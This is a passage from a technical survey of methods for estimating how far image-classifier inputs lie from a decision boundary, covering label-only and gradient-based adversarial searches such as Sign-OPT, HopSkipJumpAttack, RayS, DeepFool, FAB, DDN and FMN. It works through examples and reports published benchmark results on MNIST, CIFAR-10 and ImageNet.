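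For photographs, the discrete cosine transform is a standard substitute for principal components. It writes an image as a sum of wave patterns, from broad, smooth ones at low frequencies to fine detail at high frequencies. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues estimated the shortest perturbation that flips the classifier's decision within separate frequency bands. On MNIST and ImageNet, perturbations were short at low frequencies and long at high ones, while on CIFAR-10 the distances were more even. When they replaced the waves with a random set of perpendicular directions, the differences disappeared, because each random direction mixes useful and useless ones.

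They also trained networks on images with their low and high frequencies swapped. On MNIST and ImageNet, the short distances largely moved to the high frequencies. The best fixed directions therefore depend on the training data. If several models are compared by sweeping the same fixed directions, a set that works well for one model may overestimate the distances of another.

### Lines to other inputs

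Another option is to aim the ray at an input with a different label. The segment between the two inputs must cross the boundary, so the directional radius is at most the distance between them. If both inputs are valid images, every point between them is valid too, and the search needs no clipping.

The crossing may still be far away. Suppose two images are 10 apart, on opposite sides of a flat boundary and each 0.25 from it. The line between them crosses the boundary halfway, at distance 5, which is 20 times the true distance. The line's cosine with the boundary normal is 0.05, almost three times that of a typical random ray but slightly below that of the best of 1,000. Such a line is therefore more useful as a starting point for a search, because it guarantees a flip, than as an estimate of the distance.

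It may also reach an unrepresentative part of the boundary. Paiton and colleagues found that the boundary in CIFAR-10 networks was less curved between two test images than between a test image and a nearby adversarial one.

### Random rays inside a useful subspace

Random rays work much better in a small subspace that contains most of the normal. If the part of the normal inside a k-dimensional subspace has length α, a random ray in that subspace typically has a cosine of α/√k. For k = 50, α = 0.8 and D = 0.25, a typical ray towards a flat boundary has a radius of about 2.2, which is shorter than the best of a million rays in all 3,072 dimensions. The best of 1,000 such rays has a radius of about 0.7. Choosing the subspace at random does not help, because α is then about √(k/n) and the typical cosine is 1/√n again.

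Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2022), in *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, show how to build a better subspace from the gradients of a two-label classifier at many inputs. They scale each gradient to length 1, compute the covariance matrix of these vectors and keep the k eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. Let s be the sum of those k eigenvalues. For any α below √s, the share of inputs whose gradient direction has a part shorter than α inside the subspace is at most

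(1 − s) / (1 − α²).

If s = 0.9 and α = 0.5, this is 0.1/0.75, or about 13%. For the other 87% of inputs, the subspace contains a flipping perturbation at most twice as long as the true distance, if the boundary is flat.

Experiments confirm that the boundaries near different images share useful directions. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) collected boundary normals from many images and found the 100 directions that best captured them. A single random vector from the span of these directions, with an L2 norm of 2,000 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, changed the labels of nearly 38% of new images. A small study, *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2022), needed a norm of 10,000 to change 40% of labels along a random direction, but 2,000 along a direction designed to work on many images. *Robustness of classifiers to universal perturbations* (2017) changed nearly 85% of labels using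 random vectors from a subspace in which the boundary curves similarly near many inputs.

A subspace can also help without access to gradients. Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018), in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, added random noise of fixed norm to 1,000 ImageNet images. Noise made only of low frequencies changed labels more often than ordinary pixel noise. It worked best when they kept the lowest eighth of the frequencies in each direction of the image, which leaves 1/64 of the dimensions.

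They then ran a gradient-guided search inside such subspaces to see how much longer the shortest perturbations became. With 1/64 of the dimensions, the search still succeeded on every image, and the mean squared perturbation was 2.5 times as large as in the full space. That is a factor of about 1.6 in L2 norm, whereas a random subspace of that size would give a factor of 8. In smaller subspaces, the success rate fell to 95.5% with 588 dimensions and to 56% with 147.

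### Fifty short directions per image

Paiton and colleagues built a separate subspace for each input. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, they used an optimiser to look for the shortest perturbation that changed the image's label while keeping all pixels in range. They then looked for the shortest one perpendicular to the first, then the shortest perpendicular to both, and so on until they had 50. They did this for networks with standard training and for networks with adversarial training, which uses perturbed images to make a network more robust.

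The accuracies they list for their two smaller networks imply the following numbers of images, out of 100, whose label changes within a given L2 distance along the first and the tenth direction:

| Training | L2 distance | First direction | Tenth direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.1 | 46 | 12 |
| Standard | 0.25 | 98 | 89 |
| Standard | 0.5 | 100 | 100 |
| Adversarial | 0.5 | 28 | 4 |
| Adversarial | 1 | 60 | 19 |
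| Adversarial | 2 | 97 | 81 |

A linear classifier could not produce such results. With ten labels, the winning label has at most nine boundary normals, one for each other label. Ignoring the limits on pixel values, the first nine perpendicular directions would span all of these normals, so moving along a tenth would never change the label. These networks had at least 50 perpendicular directions that changed it. The flat-boundary calculation thus describes typical random rays fairly well but understates how many directions reach a boundary within a short distance.

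Next, Paiton and colleagues drew 100 random directions inside each subspace and used bisection to find the boundary along each direction. The distances grew slowly and smoothly as they enlarged the subspace from one dimension to 50, so the boundary is also close in directions that lie between the original 50. A hundred rays were enough for a stable average, since ten repetitions for one image in the 50-dimensional subspace gave a mean distance of 0.0933 with a standard deviation of 0.0007 between repetitions.

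However, these distances cover only the rays that reached the boundary within the valid pixel range. Depending on the subspace, up to 60% of rays left the range first for the network with standard training, and up to 40% for the network with adversarial training. The problem was worse on MNIST, where most pixels are close to fully black or white. In six-dimensional subspaces, 90% of rays left the range before reaching the boundary for the network with standard training. Rays with a longer distance to the boundary are more likely to leave the range first, so excluding them makes the average distance too short. Excluding them does not affect the smallest radius among valid images, which is the number needed in a search for the true distance.

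Clipping the rays instead would bend them. Paiton and colleagues measured this effect on 100 MNIST images, using a method from an earlier study. The method sweeps 784 random perpendicular directions and clips each perturbed image. After clipping, no two directions were still perpendicular, and most angles between them were far below 90 degrees. The clipped sweep therefore covered the space around the image much less evenly than 784 perpendicular directions would have.

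## Improving the direction when only labels can be seen

The rays in a sweep are fixed in advance. A label-only search can do much better by basing each new ray on the labels seen so far.

### Bisecting many rays at once

Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010), in *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, proposed multi-line search, which bisects many rays together using one shared lower limit and one shared upper limit on the distance. Each round tests the rays one after another at the geometric mean of the two limits. If the label flips on a ray, that distance becomes the upper limit, the round ends, and the search drops the rays already tested in that round without a flip. If the label flips on none of the rays, the distance becomes the lower limit. The search stops when the ratio of the upper limit to the lower limit is at most 1 + ε.

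For the two-feature classifier from the first section, with the input (1, 1), the four axis rays and starting limits of 0.5 and 4, the first test distance is 1.41. At that distance, the label stays the same along (1, 0), which has a radius of 1.67, and flips along (0, 1), which has a radius of 1.25. The search drops (1, 0) and lowers the upper limit to 1.41. Four more rounds narrow the limits to 1.24 and 1.33.

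If the region of the original label is convex and the search uses all 2n axis rays, the result is at most 1 + ε times the true L1 distance. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. The proof uses the corners of the L1 ball of radius C, each of which changes a single feature by C. Any perturbation δ of L1 norm C is a weighted average of these corners, in which the corner for feature i has weight |δᵢ|/C. If all the corners keep the original label, then by convexity every average of them does too. A round without flips therefore gives a certified lower bound from labels alone. Convexity also makes it safe to drop a ray, because a ray that has the original label at some distance must also have it everywhere closer.

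The search needs at most 2nL queries, where L is the number of rounds. For a CIFAR-10 image with starting limits of 0.1 and 10 and ε = 0.01, L is 9, so the maximum is about 55,000 queries. A variant first halves the interval about √L times on one ray and then tests the others at the resulting lower limit, so its worst case grows with n√L instead of nL. The longer paper, *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010), shows that the L1 problem generally remains tractable if the region of the other label is the convex one. Testing only the ball's corners is then not enough, because the ball can touch that region at a point between corners.

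The guarantee is much weaker in other norms. An L1 ball of radius C contains an L2 ball of radius only C/√n, so for a CIFAR-10 image the L2 distance could be 55 times smaller than the L1 distance.

The guarantee does not hold for neural networks, because their regions need not be convex. Suppose the two-feature classifier also returned label A inside a small disc of radius 0.05 around (1.3, 1.3). The true L1 distance would be about 0.53, but none of the axis rays touches the disc, so the search would still end with limits of 1.24 and 1.33. The lower limit would be false, and the upper limit would be valid but loose.

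### Measuring how the radius changes

Opt, the search that Cheng and colleagues built on the directional radius, turns the ray a little at a time. It describes the ray by a vector θ of any length, draws a random Gaussian vector u, and computes

(g(θ + βu) − g(θ)) / β · u,

with β = 0.005. This is a finite-difference estimate of how g changes when the ray turns towards u. Opt averages 20 such estimates, moves θ in the opposite direction, and tries several step sizes.

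In the two-feature example, let θ = (1, 0) and u = (0, 1). Turning slightly towards the second feature reduces the radius from 1.6667 to 1.6557, which gives a slope of about −2.2. The bisections must be precise to measure such a small change, because a tolerance of 0.001 could shift the estimated slope by 0.2.

Cheng and colleagues prove that Opt approaches a stationary point, a direction in which a slight turn does not change the radius to first order. The proof assumes that the gradient of g changes at a bounded rate and that the bisections are precise enough. The radius at a stationary point may be much larger than the distance to the nearest part of the boundary.

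Opt needs many queries because every radius requires its own bisection. On CIFAR-10, its average L2 distance was 0.205 after about 41,000 queries per image and 0.145 after 134,000. A gradient-guided attack in the same comparison reached 0.101.

### One query per comparison

A search can find out whether a new ray has a shorter radius without measuring that radius. *Sign-OPT* (Cheng, Singh and colleagues, 2019) tests the new ray once, at the radius of the current one. If the label flips there, the new radius is no longer than the current one, and the comparison counts as −1. Otherwise it counts as +1. Sign-OPT multiplies the random vector behind each new ray by that ray's result, adds up the products for 200 vectors, and moves the current direction θ opposite to the sum. It then measures the new radius by bisection.

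*Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-Label Attacks with Transfer-Based Priors* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) derives the expected cosine between such an estimate and the true gradient of g. With q perpendicular random vectors and n coordinates, it is approximately √(2q/(πn)), or 0.20 for 200 vectors and a CIFAR-10 image. Exact slopes along the same 200 vectors would raise it only to √(q/n) = 0.26. If each slope took ten queries, 200 queries would give only 20 slopes and a cosine of about 0.08, so many crude comparisons give a better estimate than a few precise slopes.

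Measured distances agree. These are the average L2 distances that the Sign-OPT paper reports for 100 CIFAR-10 images:

| Queries per image | Opt | Sign-OPT |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.77 | 0.26 |
| 8,000 | 0.43 | 0.16 |
| 12,000 | 0.33 | 0.13 |

A gradient-guided attack averaged 0.25 on the same images, so its estimates were also loose.

The paper's convergence theorem explains little of this success. It bounds the expected size of the gradient by a constant times √n/√T + n/√Q, where T is the number of updates and Q is the number of random vectors per update. The second term does not shrink as T grows, and for a CIFAR-10 image with Q = 200 it is 217.

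The one-query comparison can also wrongly judge a new ray to be longer, because the label may have changed and changed back before the tested distance. A flip at that distance does prove that the new ray is at least as short. In Sign-OPT, one wrong result among 200 does little harm.

### Walking along the boundary

HopSkipJumpAttack, from Chen and colleagues, keeps a point on the boundary and moves it closer to the input. Each iteration has four steps:

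1. Bisect between the input and a point with a different label to find a boundary point.
2. Test random points very close to it, 100 in the first iteration and more later. Average their offsets, counting those that flip as positive and the others as negative. The average approximates the boundary's normal.
3. Step from the boundary point along this normal, into the region of the other label. If the label there is the original one, halve the step until it isn't.
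4. Bisect from the new point back towards the input.

In iteration t, the search first tries a step size equal to the current distance divided by √t. In the two-feature example, suppose the search starts on the ray (1, 0), at distance 1.67, and estimates the normal (0.6, 0.8) exactly. The first iteration reduces the distance to 1.12 and the second to 1.04, compared with a true distance of 1.

HopSkipJumpAttack and Sign-OPT collect almost the same information. The gradient of g points opposite to the part of the normal that is perpendicular to the ray, so the normal is enough to determine which way to turn the ray. The Sign-OPT paper reports that the two needed similar numbers of queries and that Sign-OPT ended at a shorter distance in some cases.

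Chen and colleagues prove that a version of the method using the exact gradient converges to a stationary point if the scores are smooth enough. There, the perturbation meets the boundary at a right angle. The nearest boundary point has this property, but so does any boundary point that is closer to the input than the boundary points around it.

For a residual network on CIFAR-10, the median L2 distance was 0.56 after 1,000 queries, 0.21 after 5,000 and 0.13 after 20,000. Opt's medians at the same query counts were 2.07, 0.77 and 0.29. Even with the better method, stopping at 5,000 queries would have overstated the median distance by at least half.

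### RayS: reversing signs

For L∞, the ball of radius r has 2ⁿ corners, each of which changes every coordinate by +r or −r. A search cannot test them all as multi-line search does for L1. Chen and Gu (2020), in *RayS*, instead start with one vector of signs and improve it:

1. Set all signs to +1. No radius is known yet.
2. Reverse the signs in one block of coordinates. The first block is the whole vector, followed by its two halves, its four quarters and so on, down to single coordinates.
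3. Test the new ray once, at the best radius found so far. If there is none, test it at L∞ distance 1, where clipping has turned every pixel value into 0 or 1.
4. If the label does not flip, undo the reversal and go on to the next block.
5. If it flips, bisect between 0 and the tested distance, always keeping the original label at the inner end and a different label at the outer end. If the final outer end is shorter than the best radius, store it and keep the new signs.

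Take a linear classifier with four features and weights (4, 3, −2, 1), and an input whose label changes when the score has risen by 6. Ignoring clipping, the search proceeds as follows:

| Signs | Score gained per unit of distance | Tested at | Label flips? | Best radius afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| − − − − | −6 | 1 | no | none |
| − − + + | −8 | 1 | no | none |
| + + − − | 8 | 1 | yes | 0.75 |
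| − + − − | 0 | 0.75 | no | 0.75 |
| + − − − | 2 | 0.75 | no | 0.75 |
| + + + − | 4 | 0.75 | no | 0.75 |
| + + − + | 10 | 0.75 | yes | 0.60 |

Only two of the seven rays need a bisection. With a tolerance of 0.001, each bisection takes ten halvings, so the search uses 27 queries. The result, 0.60, is the true L∞ distance, because the absolute weights add up to 10 and 6/10 = 0.6.

Chen and Gu prove that, with enough queries, the version that reverses one coordinate at a time ends at a local optimum, which they define as a sign vector whose radius no single reversal can shorten. The proof is by contradiction. If some reversal did shorten the radius, the search would find it on its next pass through the coordinates and would not have ended.

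For a linear classifier, a local optimum that reaches the boundary also gives the true distance. If a sign disagreed with its weight, reversing it would make the score rise faster along the ray and shorten the radius. For other classifiers, a local optimum can overestimate the distance. Suppose the label changes only when two features both rise by at least 0.5 or both fall by at least 0.2. The signs (+, +) have radius 0.5, and reversing either one alone gives a ray along which the label never changes. They are therefore a local optimum, although (−, −) has radius 0.2. Here, RayS would find the shorter ray because it reverses the whole vector first, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

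The theorem also requires more queries than many searches are allowed. For a CIFAR-10 image, one run through all block sizes down to single coordinates takes 7,167 tests, plus the bisections. For a 224 × 224 ImageNet photograph, the same run takes over 400,000 tests, plus the bisections. A search limited to 10,000 queries on such a photograph does not reach blocks smaller than about 18 values.

### How the skip test can discard a shorter ray

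The proof assumes that the search detects every shorter ray, but step 3 checks the label at only one distance. In the four-feature example, suppose the ray (+, +, +, +) also passes through a small pocket of another label between distances 0.3 and 0.4. This ray differs in only one sign from the final vector, (+, +, −, +). On its next pass, RayS tests the ray at 0.6, finds the original label and discards it, although its radius is 0.3. The search then ends at a vector that is not a local optimum, because a neighbouring ray has half its radius.

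The theorem therefore needs a further condition, such as that every ray keeps its new label from its first crossing up to the distance at which RayS tests it. If this condition fails, the returned radius is still a valid upper bound. Testing each rejected ray at several smaller distances would catch the wider pockets, but using five tests instead of one would increase a pass over single coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image from 3,072 to 15,360 queries. Adding these tests only in a final pass, after the radius has stopped falling, may take fewer queries.

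RayS finds much shorter L∞ distances than earlier label-only searches. Chen and Gu compared it with Sign-OPT and HopSkipJumpAttack on five CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist perturbations, using up to 40,000 queries per image. For a network with adversarial training, the average distance was 0.202 with Sign-OPT, 0.060 with HopSkipJumpAttack and 0.038 with RayS. RayS also gave the smallest average for each of the other four networks. Sign-OPT did poorly partly because it is designed for L2 distances. The RayS averages barely changed after about 10,000 queries, but a search stuck at a local optimum would level off in the same way.

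Some differences between published results may come from settings or implementations. For a pretrained 50-layer residual network on ImageNet, Chen and Gu report that HopSkipJumpAttack found a flip within L∞ distance 0.05 for only 19.9% of images in 10,000 queries. Chen and colleagues report a median distance of 0.017 after 5,000 queries for the same kind of network, so at least half of their images had a flip well within 0.05. Chen and Gu used 1,000 images and Chen and colleagues used 100 from ten classes, but the difference in samples seems unlikely to explain such a large gap.

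### Gradients from other models

Ma and colleagues use other models to decide how to turn the ray. They take a second model whose gradients are available, find its boundary along the current ray by bisection, and compute how turning the ray would change the radius on that model. If the two models have similar boundaries, a turn that shortens the radius on the second model should also shorten it on the model under test.

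Their method Prior-OPT measures the slope of g along this suggested direction. It also combines sign comparisons for random vectors into one further direction and measures the slope along that. Each direction then counts in proportion to its slope, so a useless suggestion does little harm. If the suggestion has cosine α with the true gradient, the expected squared cosine of the combined estimate is about

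α² + (1 − α²) · 2q/(πn).

For an ImageNet photograph of 299 × 299 pixels, 200 random vectors alone give a cosine of 0.02. Adding a suggestion with α = 0.1 raises the cosine to 0.10.

A simpler variant, Prior-Sign-OPT, uses only the sign of the slope along the suggestion, so the suggestion gets the same weight as each random vector. With 200 vectors in total, even a perfect suggestion would give a cosine of only 1/√200 ≈ 0.07, which for a CIFAR-10 image is worse than having no suggestion.

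### Faster convergence

*Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) adds momentum to the direction updates. Its ARS-OPT method keeps a second vector that accumulates past updates, estimates the gradient at a point between this vector and the current direction, and uses the estimate to update both. PARS-OPT also uses information from other models.

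If the directional radius g is smooth and convex, an idealised version of the momentum method provably reduces the remaining excess in radius as 1/T² after T updates, compared with (ln T)/T for Sign-OPT. A convex function's value at a midpoint never exceeds the average of its values at the two ends. The directional radius breaks this rule even for a linear classifier, because it depends on the direction of θ but not on its length. In the two-feature example, g is 1.67 at (1, 0) and 1 at (0.06, 0.08), which average 1.33, but it is 1.52 at the midpoint (0.53, 0.04). Because the proof's convexity assumption fails, the evidence for momentum comes from experiments.

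Xu and colleagues compared mean L2 distances over 1,000 ImageNet images for two networks, Inception-v4 and Swin Transformer:

| Search | Inception-v4, 2,000 queries | Inception-v4, 10,000 queries | Swin, 2,000 queries | Swin, 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJumpAttack | 44.53 | 11.65 | 45.86 | 10.64 |
| Sign-OPT | 48.23 | 8.79 | 53.40 | 9.90 |
| ARS-OPT | 46.60 | 9.30 | 41.91 | 7.21 |
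| ARS-OPT in a subspace | 25.02 | 3.92 | 23.04 | 3.99 |
| Prior-OPT, one other model | 18.13 | 4.03 | 39.45 | 9.62 |
| Prior-OPT, two other models | 13.42 | 3.12 | 17.98 | 4.90 |
| PARS-OPT, two other models | 9.91 | 3.05 | 12.73 | 3.23 |

Momentum alone helped on Swin, but it did slightly worse than Sign-OPT on Inception-v4 after 10,000 queries. Drawing the random vectors from a 9,408-dimensional subspace more than halved ARS-OPT's distance on Inception-v4 after 10,000 queries, without using any other model.

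How much another model helps depends on which model is used. For Swin, a transformer, suggestions from a convolutional network hardly changed the distance at 10,000 queries, but adding a second helper model with a transformer design halved it. If an evaluator uses the same helper models for every network, the networks least like the helpers may look more robust than they are. The query counts in the table also exclude passes through the helper models, which take computing time.

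### Better starting directions

Until RayS finds its first flip, it tests only vectors that differ from the all-plus vector in one block. As the blocks shrink, these vectors become nearly identical. In *GuidedRay*, Yuan and colleagues measured an average cosine of 0.994 between pairs of RayS candidates on CIFAR-10.

When any change of label counts, GuidedRay instead starts by testing up to 50 random sign vectors, each at a single distance, and passes the first one that flips to RayS. Yuan and colleagues report the share of images with a flip within a fixed L∞ distance instead of the distances themselves:

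| Dataset and distance | RayS, 500 queries | GuidedRay, 500 queries | RayS, 5,000 queries | GuidedRay, 5,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.01 | 10.7% | 16.9% | 54.1% | 56.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 0.01 | 28.3% | 36.6% | 74.3% | 75.8% |
| ImageNet, 0.03 | 47.9% | 46.7% | 93.4% | 93.9% |

The better start helps most when queries are scarce, and on ImageNet it makes almost no difference.

It matters much more when the search has to reach one particular label. GuidedRay then takes an image that already has this label, varies it by rotating, cropping, recolouring or adding noise, and uses the signs of its differences from the input. For a randomly chosen label on CIFAR-10, it found a flip to that label within L∞ distance 0.03 for 81.0% of images in 5,000 queries, compared with 38.9% for RayS. Such searches can also help estimate the true distance, which is the smallest of the distances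 to the individual labels. Running one for each of the nine other CIFAR-10 labels would use nine query budgets, but it would test directions that a single run might miss.

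## Using gradients to choose the direction

An evaluator who has a network's weights can compute the gradient of its scores, which points in the direction of fastest change. One backward pass gives the slope for every coordinate, whereas a label-only search may need hundreds of queries to roughly estimate one direction.

### The first-order estimate

Let m(x) be the gap between the score of the original label and the score of one rival. For a small perturbation δ,

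m(x + δ) ≈ m(x) + ∇m(x)·δ.

Setting the right-hand side to zero replaces the true boundary with a flat one. The formula for linear classifiers then gives the first-order estimate of the distance,

m(x) / ‖∇m(x)‖\*.

When there are several rival classes, the search takes the smallest result, as with a linear classifier. In L2, the suggested perturbation points opposite to the gradient of the gap.

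Suppose a classifier returns label A when the gap 1 + (1 − x₁)² − x₂ is positive and label B when it is negative. The boundary is a parabola with its lowest point at (1, 1). At the input (0, 0), the gap is 2 and its gradient is (−2, −1), so the L2 estimate is 2/√5 = 0.89 and the suggested point is (0.8, 0.4). The gap there is still 0.64, so the label is still A. The nearest boundary point is (0.69, 1.10), at distance 1.30. The estimate is about 30% too low because raising x₁ reduces the gap less and less as x₁ approaches 1.

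The estimate is too high for the input (1, 2), on the other side of the same boundary. This input has label B, a gap of 1 and a gradient of norm 1, so the estimate is 1. A step of that length in the direction given by the gradient reaches the boundary at (1, 1), but the boundary points (0.29, 1.5) and (1.71, 1.5) are only 0.87 from the input.

The estimate also depends on how the scores behave away from the boundary. For example, replacing the gap m with m³ leaves every label unchanged but divides the estimate by three. The estimate is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the distance to the boundary until a test at the suggested point shows that the label flips.

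### DeepFool

DeepFool, from Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, repeats the first-order step from each new point until the label changes. In the parabola example, it moves from (0.8, 0.4) to (1.02, 0.95) and then to (1.02, 1.00), where the gap is almost zero. It then multiplies the whole perturbation by 1.02 to cross the boundary. The final perturbation has a norm of 1.46, 12% more than the true distance.

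DeepFool overshoots here because each step takes the shortest path to the boundary from the current point, ignoring the original input. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call the method greedy and give no guarantee that it finds the smallest perturbation. In their experiments, it usually needed fewer than three iterations.

How much DeepFool overshoots depends on the network. In *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) compared DeepFool with an older attack that minimises a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and a penalty for keeping the original label. On a CIFAR-10 network with standard training, DeepFool's median L2 distance was 0.150 with about 25 gradients per image, while the older attack's was 0.145 with about 36,000.

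On an adversarially trained MNIST network, DeepFool's average distance was 4.96, while taking the shortest flip from three attacks gave 1.69. DeepFool also reversed the robustness ranking of this network and a second one. At L2 distance 1.5, their accuracies were 93.1% and 92.7% under DeepFool, but 67.3% and 87.2% under the three attacks together.

### Pulling the search back towards the input

The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB), which Croce and Hein (2020) introduced in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, keeps the original input in view. Each iteration has four steps:

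1. Replace the boundary with the flat one that the gradients at the current point suggest.
2. Find the point on this flat boundary nearest to the current point, and the point on it nearest to the original input.
3. Move to a weighted average of the two, going slightly too far so as to cross the true boundary.
4. If the label flips, record the perturbation and move a tenth of the way back towards the input.

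The weight on the second point is

α = d / (d + d₀),

where d and d₀ are the distances from the current point and from the original input to the flat boundary. Croce and Hein capped α at 0.1 for MNIST and CIFAR-10. The flat boundary is accurate only near the current point, so the search should not jump all the way to a point chosen for the distant input.

In the parabola example, FAB with these settings first finds a flip in its second iteration, at distance 1.40. By the fifth iteration it has found one at 1.31, and the true distance is 1.30. After the last iteration, FAB searches the line between its best point and the input for a closer crossing.

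DeepFool finds the nearest point on the flat boundary and then clips it to the allowed pixel values, which can move it off that boundary. FAB directly finds the nearest point on the boundary that satisfies the pixel limits. Each iteration takes two forward passes and one backward pass, but the standard version needs gradients for every label, which takes a lot of computation with the 1,000 labels of ImageNet. Another version reduces the computation by considering one rival label per run.

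Croce and Hein compared FAB with DeepFool and projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated gradient steps to increase the model's loss inside a ball of fixed radius. Over six MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks and five L2 distances for each, the average robust accuracy was 56.1% under DeepFool, 44.9% under PGD and 35.6% under FAB. PGD and FAB each had 100 starting points per image. On a reduced version of ImageNet, PGD did slightly better than FAB in L2, lowering robust accuracy to 31.8% compared with 33.2% for FAB.

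### Adjusting the permitted radius

A search can also keep its perturbation within a radius and change that radius as it goes. Rony and colleagues' method, DDN, takes a gradient step that increases the model's loss. It then multiplies the radius by 0.95 if the previous point flipped the label, or by 1.05 if it did not, and rescales the perturbation to the new radius.

DDN adjusts its radius using only the label, so it doesn't need a weight between the size of the perturbation and the change in label. For the older weighted-sum attack, the best weight on MNIST ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵ depending on the image, so the attack has to try many values. In DDN, one reduction followed by one increase multiplies the radius by 0.9975, so the radius falls slowly while the search moves back and forth across the boundary. On the CIFAR-10 network with standard training, DDN's median distance after 100 iterations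 was 0.133, compared with 0.145 for the weighted-sum attack.

The number of iterations limits how far the radius can move. DDN starts with a radius of 1, so reaching 0.13 takes 40 reductions in a row. FMN, from Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, instead uses the first-order estimate to set the radius until it finds its first flip:

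new radius = ‖δ‖ + m(x + δ) / ‖∇m(x + δ)‖\*.

At the point (0.8, 0.4) in the parabola example, the perturbation has norm 0.89 and the estimate adds 0.59. The new radius of 1.49 is already large enough to include the nearest boundary point.

Once FMN has found its first flip, it shrinks the radius after every flip and enlarges it after every failure, by a percentage that falls towards 0.01%. After a flip, it also never sets the radius above the norm of the best perturbation found so far. Unlike DDN, which always stretches the perturbation to the surface of the ball, FMN can leave it inside, which makes FMN easier to use with norms other than L2. *HO-FMN* (2024), a refinement that searches for good settings of FMN, describes the initial phase as exploration without a limit on the radius.

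Pintor and colleagues compared the three methods on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network and an MNIST network trained using interval bounds, which limit how far the network's scores can move when the input changes. They gave each search at least 1,000 forward passes. The table shows median L2 distances, first with the same settings for all images and then with the best of several runs for each image.

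| Search | CIFAR-10, same settings | CIFAR-10, best run | MNIST, same settings | MNIST, best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAB | 0.77 | 0.66 | 16.30 | 2.97 |
| DDN | 0.66 | 0.64 | 1.15 | 0.79 |
| FMN | 0.67 | 0.61 | 1.56 | 0.94 |

The three searches nearly agree on the CIFAR-10 network. On the MNIST network, FAB's median with the same settings for all images is 14 times DDN's. DDN's median of 1.15 is itself at least 45% too high, since better settings reduced it to 0.79. Pintor and colleagues suggest that such networks may have noisy gradients and flat regions around the inputs, which would make the first steps of a search unreliable.

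### Line search along the gradient

A method that needs less computation calculates gradients only at the input and then searches along the rays they define. *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks* (Brau, Rossolini and colleagues, 2022) describes two versions. For each rival label, Closest Boundary follows the ray along which the gap between the predicted label's score and the rival's initially closes fastest, and looks for the first point where the two scores are equal. It returns the shortest of these distances. Fast Outer Boundary follows a single ray, based on the gap to the highest-scoring rival, so it needs only one line search however many labels there are.

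Both methods can use a form of bisection that reduces the chance of missing an early crossing. It tests a large distance, then half of it, then a quarter, and so on, and begins bisecting from the shortest of these distances at which the gap is negative. It can still miss a narrow crossing between the tested distances.

Brau and colleagues prove a bound on the error. If D is the true L2 distance and t is the distance to the first crossing on the gradient ray, then

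D ≤ t ≤ ρD

for every input closer to the boundary than some distance σ. The factor ρ can be any number between √2 and 2, and σ depends on which one is chosen.

The upper bound rests on two conditions. The gradient at the input must point within an angle α of the gradient at the nearest boundary point, where α is less than 45°. Within distance D of that point, the boundary must also stay within D cos 2α of a flat surface. The ray then has to cross the boundary before it has travelled

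(D + D cos 2α) / cos α = 2D cos α,

so ρ = 2 cos α. A smaller ρ allows a larger error in the direction but requires a flatter boundary. As ρ approaches √2, the boundary has to become completely flat.

Both conditions hold close enough to a smooth boundary. Brau and colleagues balance them at ρ ≈ 1.46, for which they derive a lower limit on σ of about

0.135 × (smallest norm of the gap's gradient) / (largest norm of its second-derivative matrix),

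taken over a neighbourhood of the boundary. The denominator measures how quickly the gradient can change. If σ were known, a result t smaller than σ would give a certified lower bound of t/ρ, because the true distance is at most t and so must also be smaller than σ. For a typical deep network, however, these derivatives are hard to bound. The proof also assumes smooth scores, whereas the scores of a ReLU network have kinks.

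The parabola example shows why the input has to be close to the boundary. The gradient ray from (0, 0) runs in the direction (2, 1) and passes below the parabola without ever meeting it. From (0.5, 1), which is much closer, the gradient ray reaches the boundary at a distance of 0.189, while the true distance is 0.188.

Brau and colleagues tested their methods on networks for four datasets. They compared the results with distances from a slow weighted-sum search that used up to 10,000 steps for each weight. The table gives average L2 distances and the researchers' estimate of σ for ρ ≈ 1.46.

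| Dataset | Closest Boundary | DeepFool | Slow search | Estimated σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.65 | 1.71 | 1.33 | 0.59 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.09 | 0.72 | 0.49 | 0.13 |
| German traffic signs | 3.67 | 3.14 | 2.62 | 0.58 |

On CIFAR-10, the average distance along the gradient ray was more than twice the average distance found by the slow search. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary found an average excess of only 6% in their ship-and-plane network. The estimated σ is well below the average distance on all four datasets, so the bound would cover only inputs unusually close to the boundary.

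The estimates of σ are also uncertain. Brau and colleagues estimated σ as the smallest distance at which the ratio between the two searches' results exceeded ρ in a random 60% of the test images. They call the slow search's result the ground truth, but it is also only an upper bound on the true distance. If it is too long, the ratio is too small and the estimate of σ can be too large. Using other attacks, they found a flip closer than t/ρ for at least one image within the estimated σ, which the bound should have ruled out.

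### Bisecting over a fixed-radius attack

Many attacks, including PGD, search for any perturbation within a given radius that flips the label, not the smallest one. An evaluator can still get a distance from such an attack by running it at different radii. *RAT* (Yan and Weng, 2025) does this to flag predictions that are probably wrong, since misclassified images tend to lie closer to the boundary. Its RR-BS algorithm doubles the radius until the attack finds a flip, then bisects between the last radius that failed and the first that succeeded.

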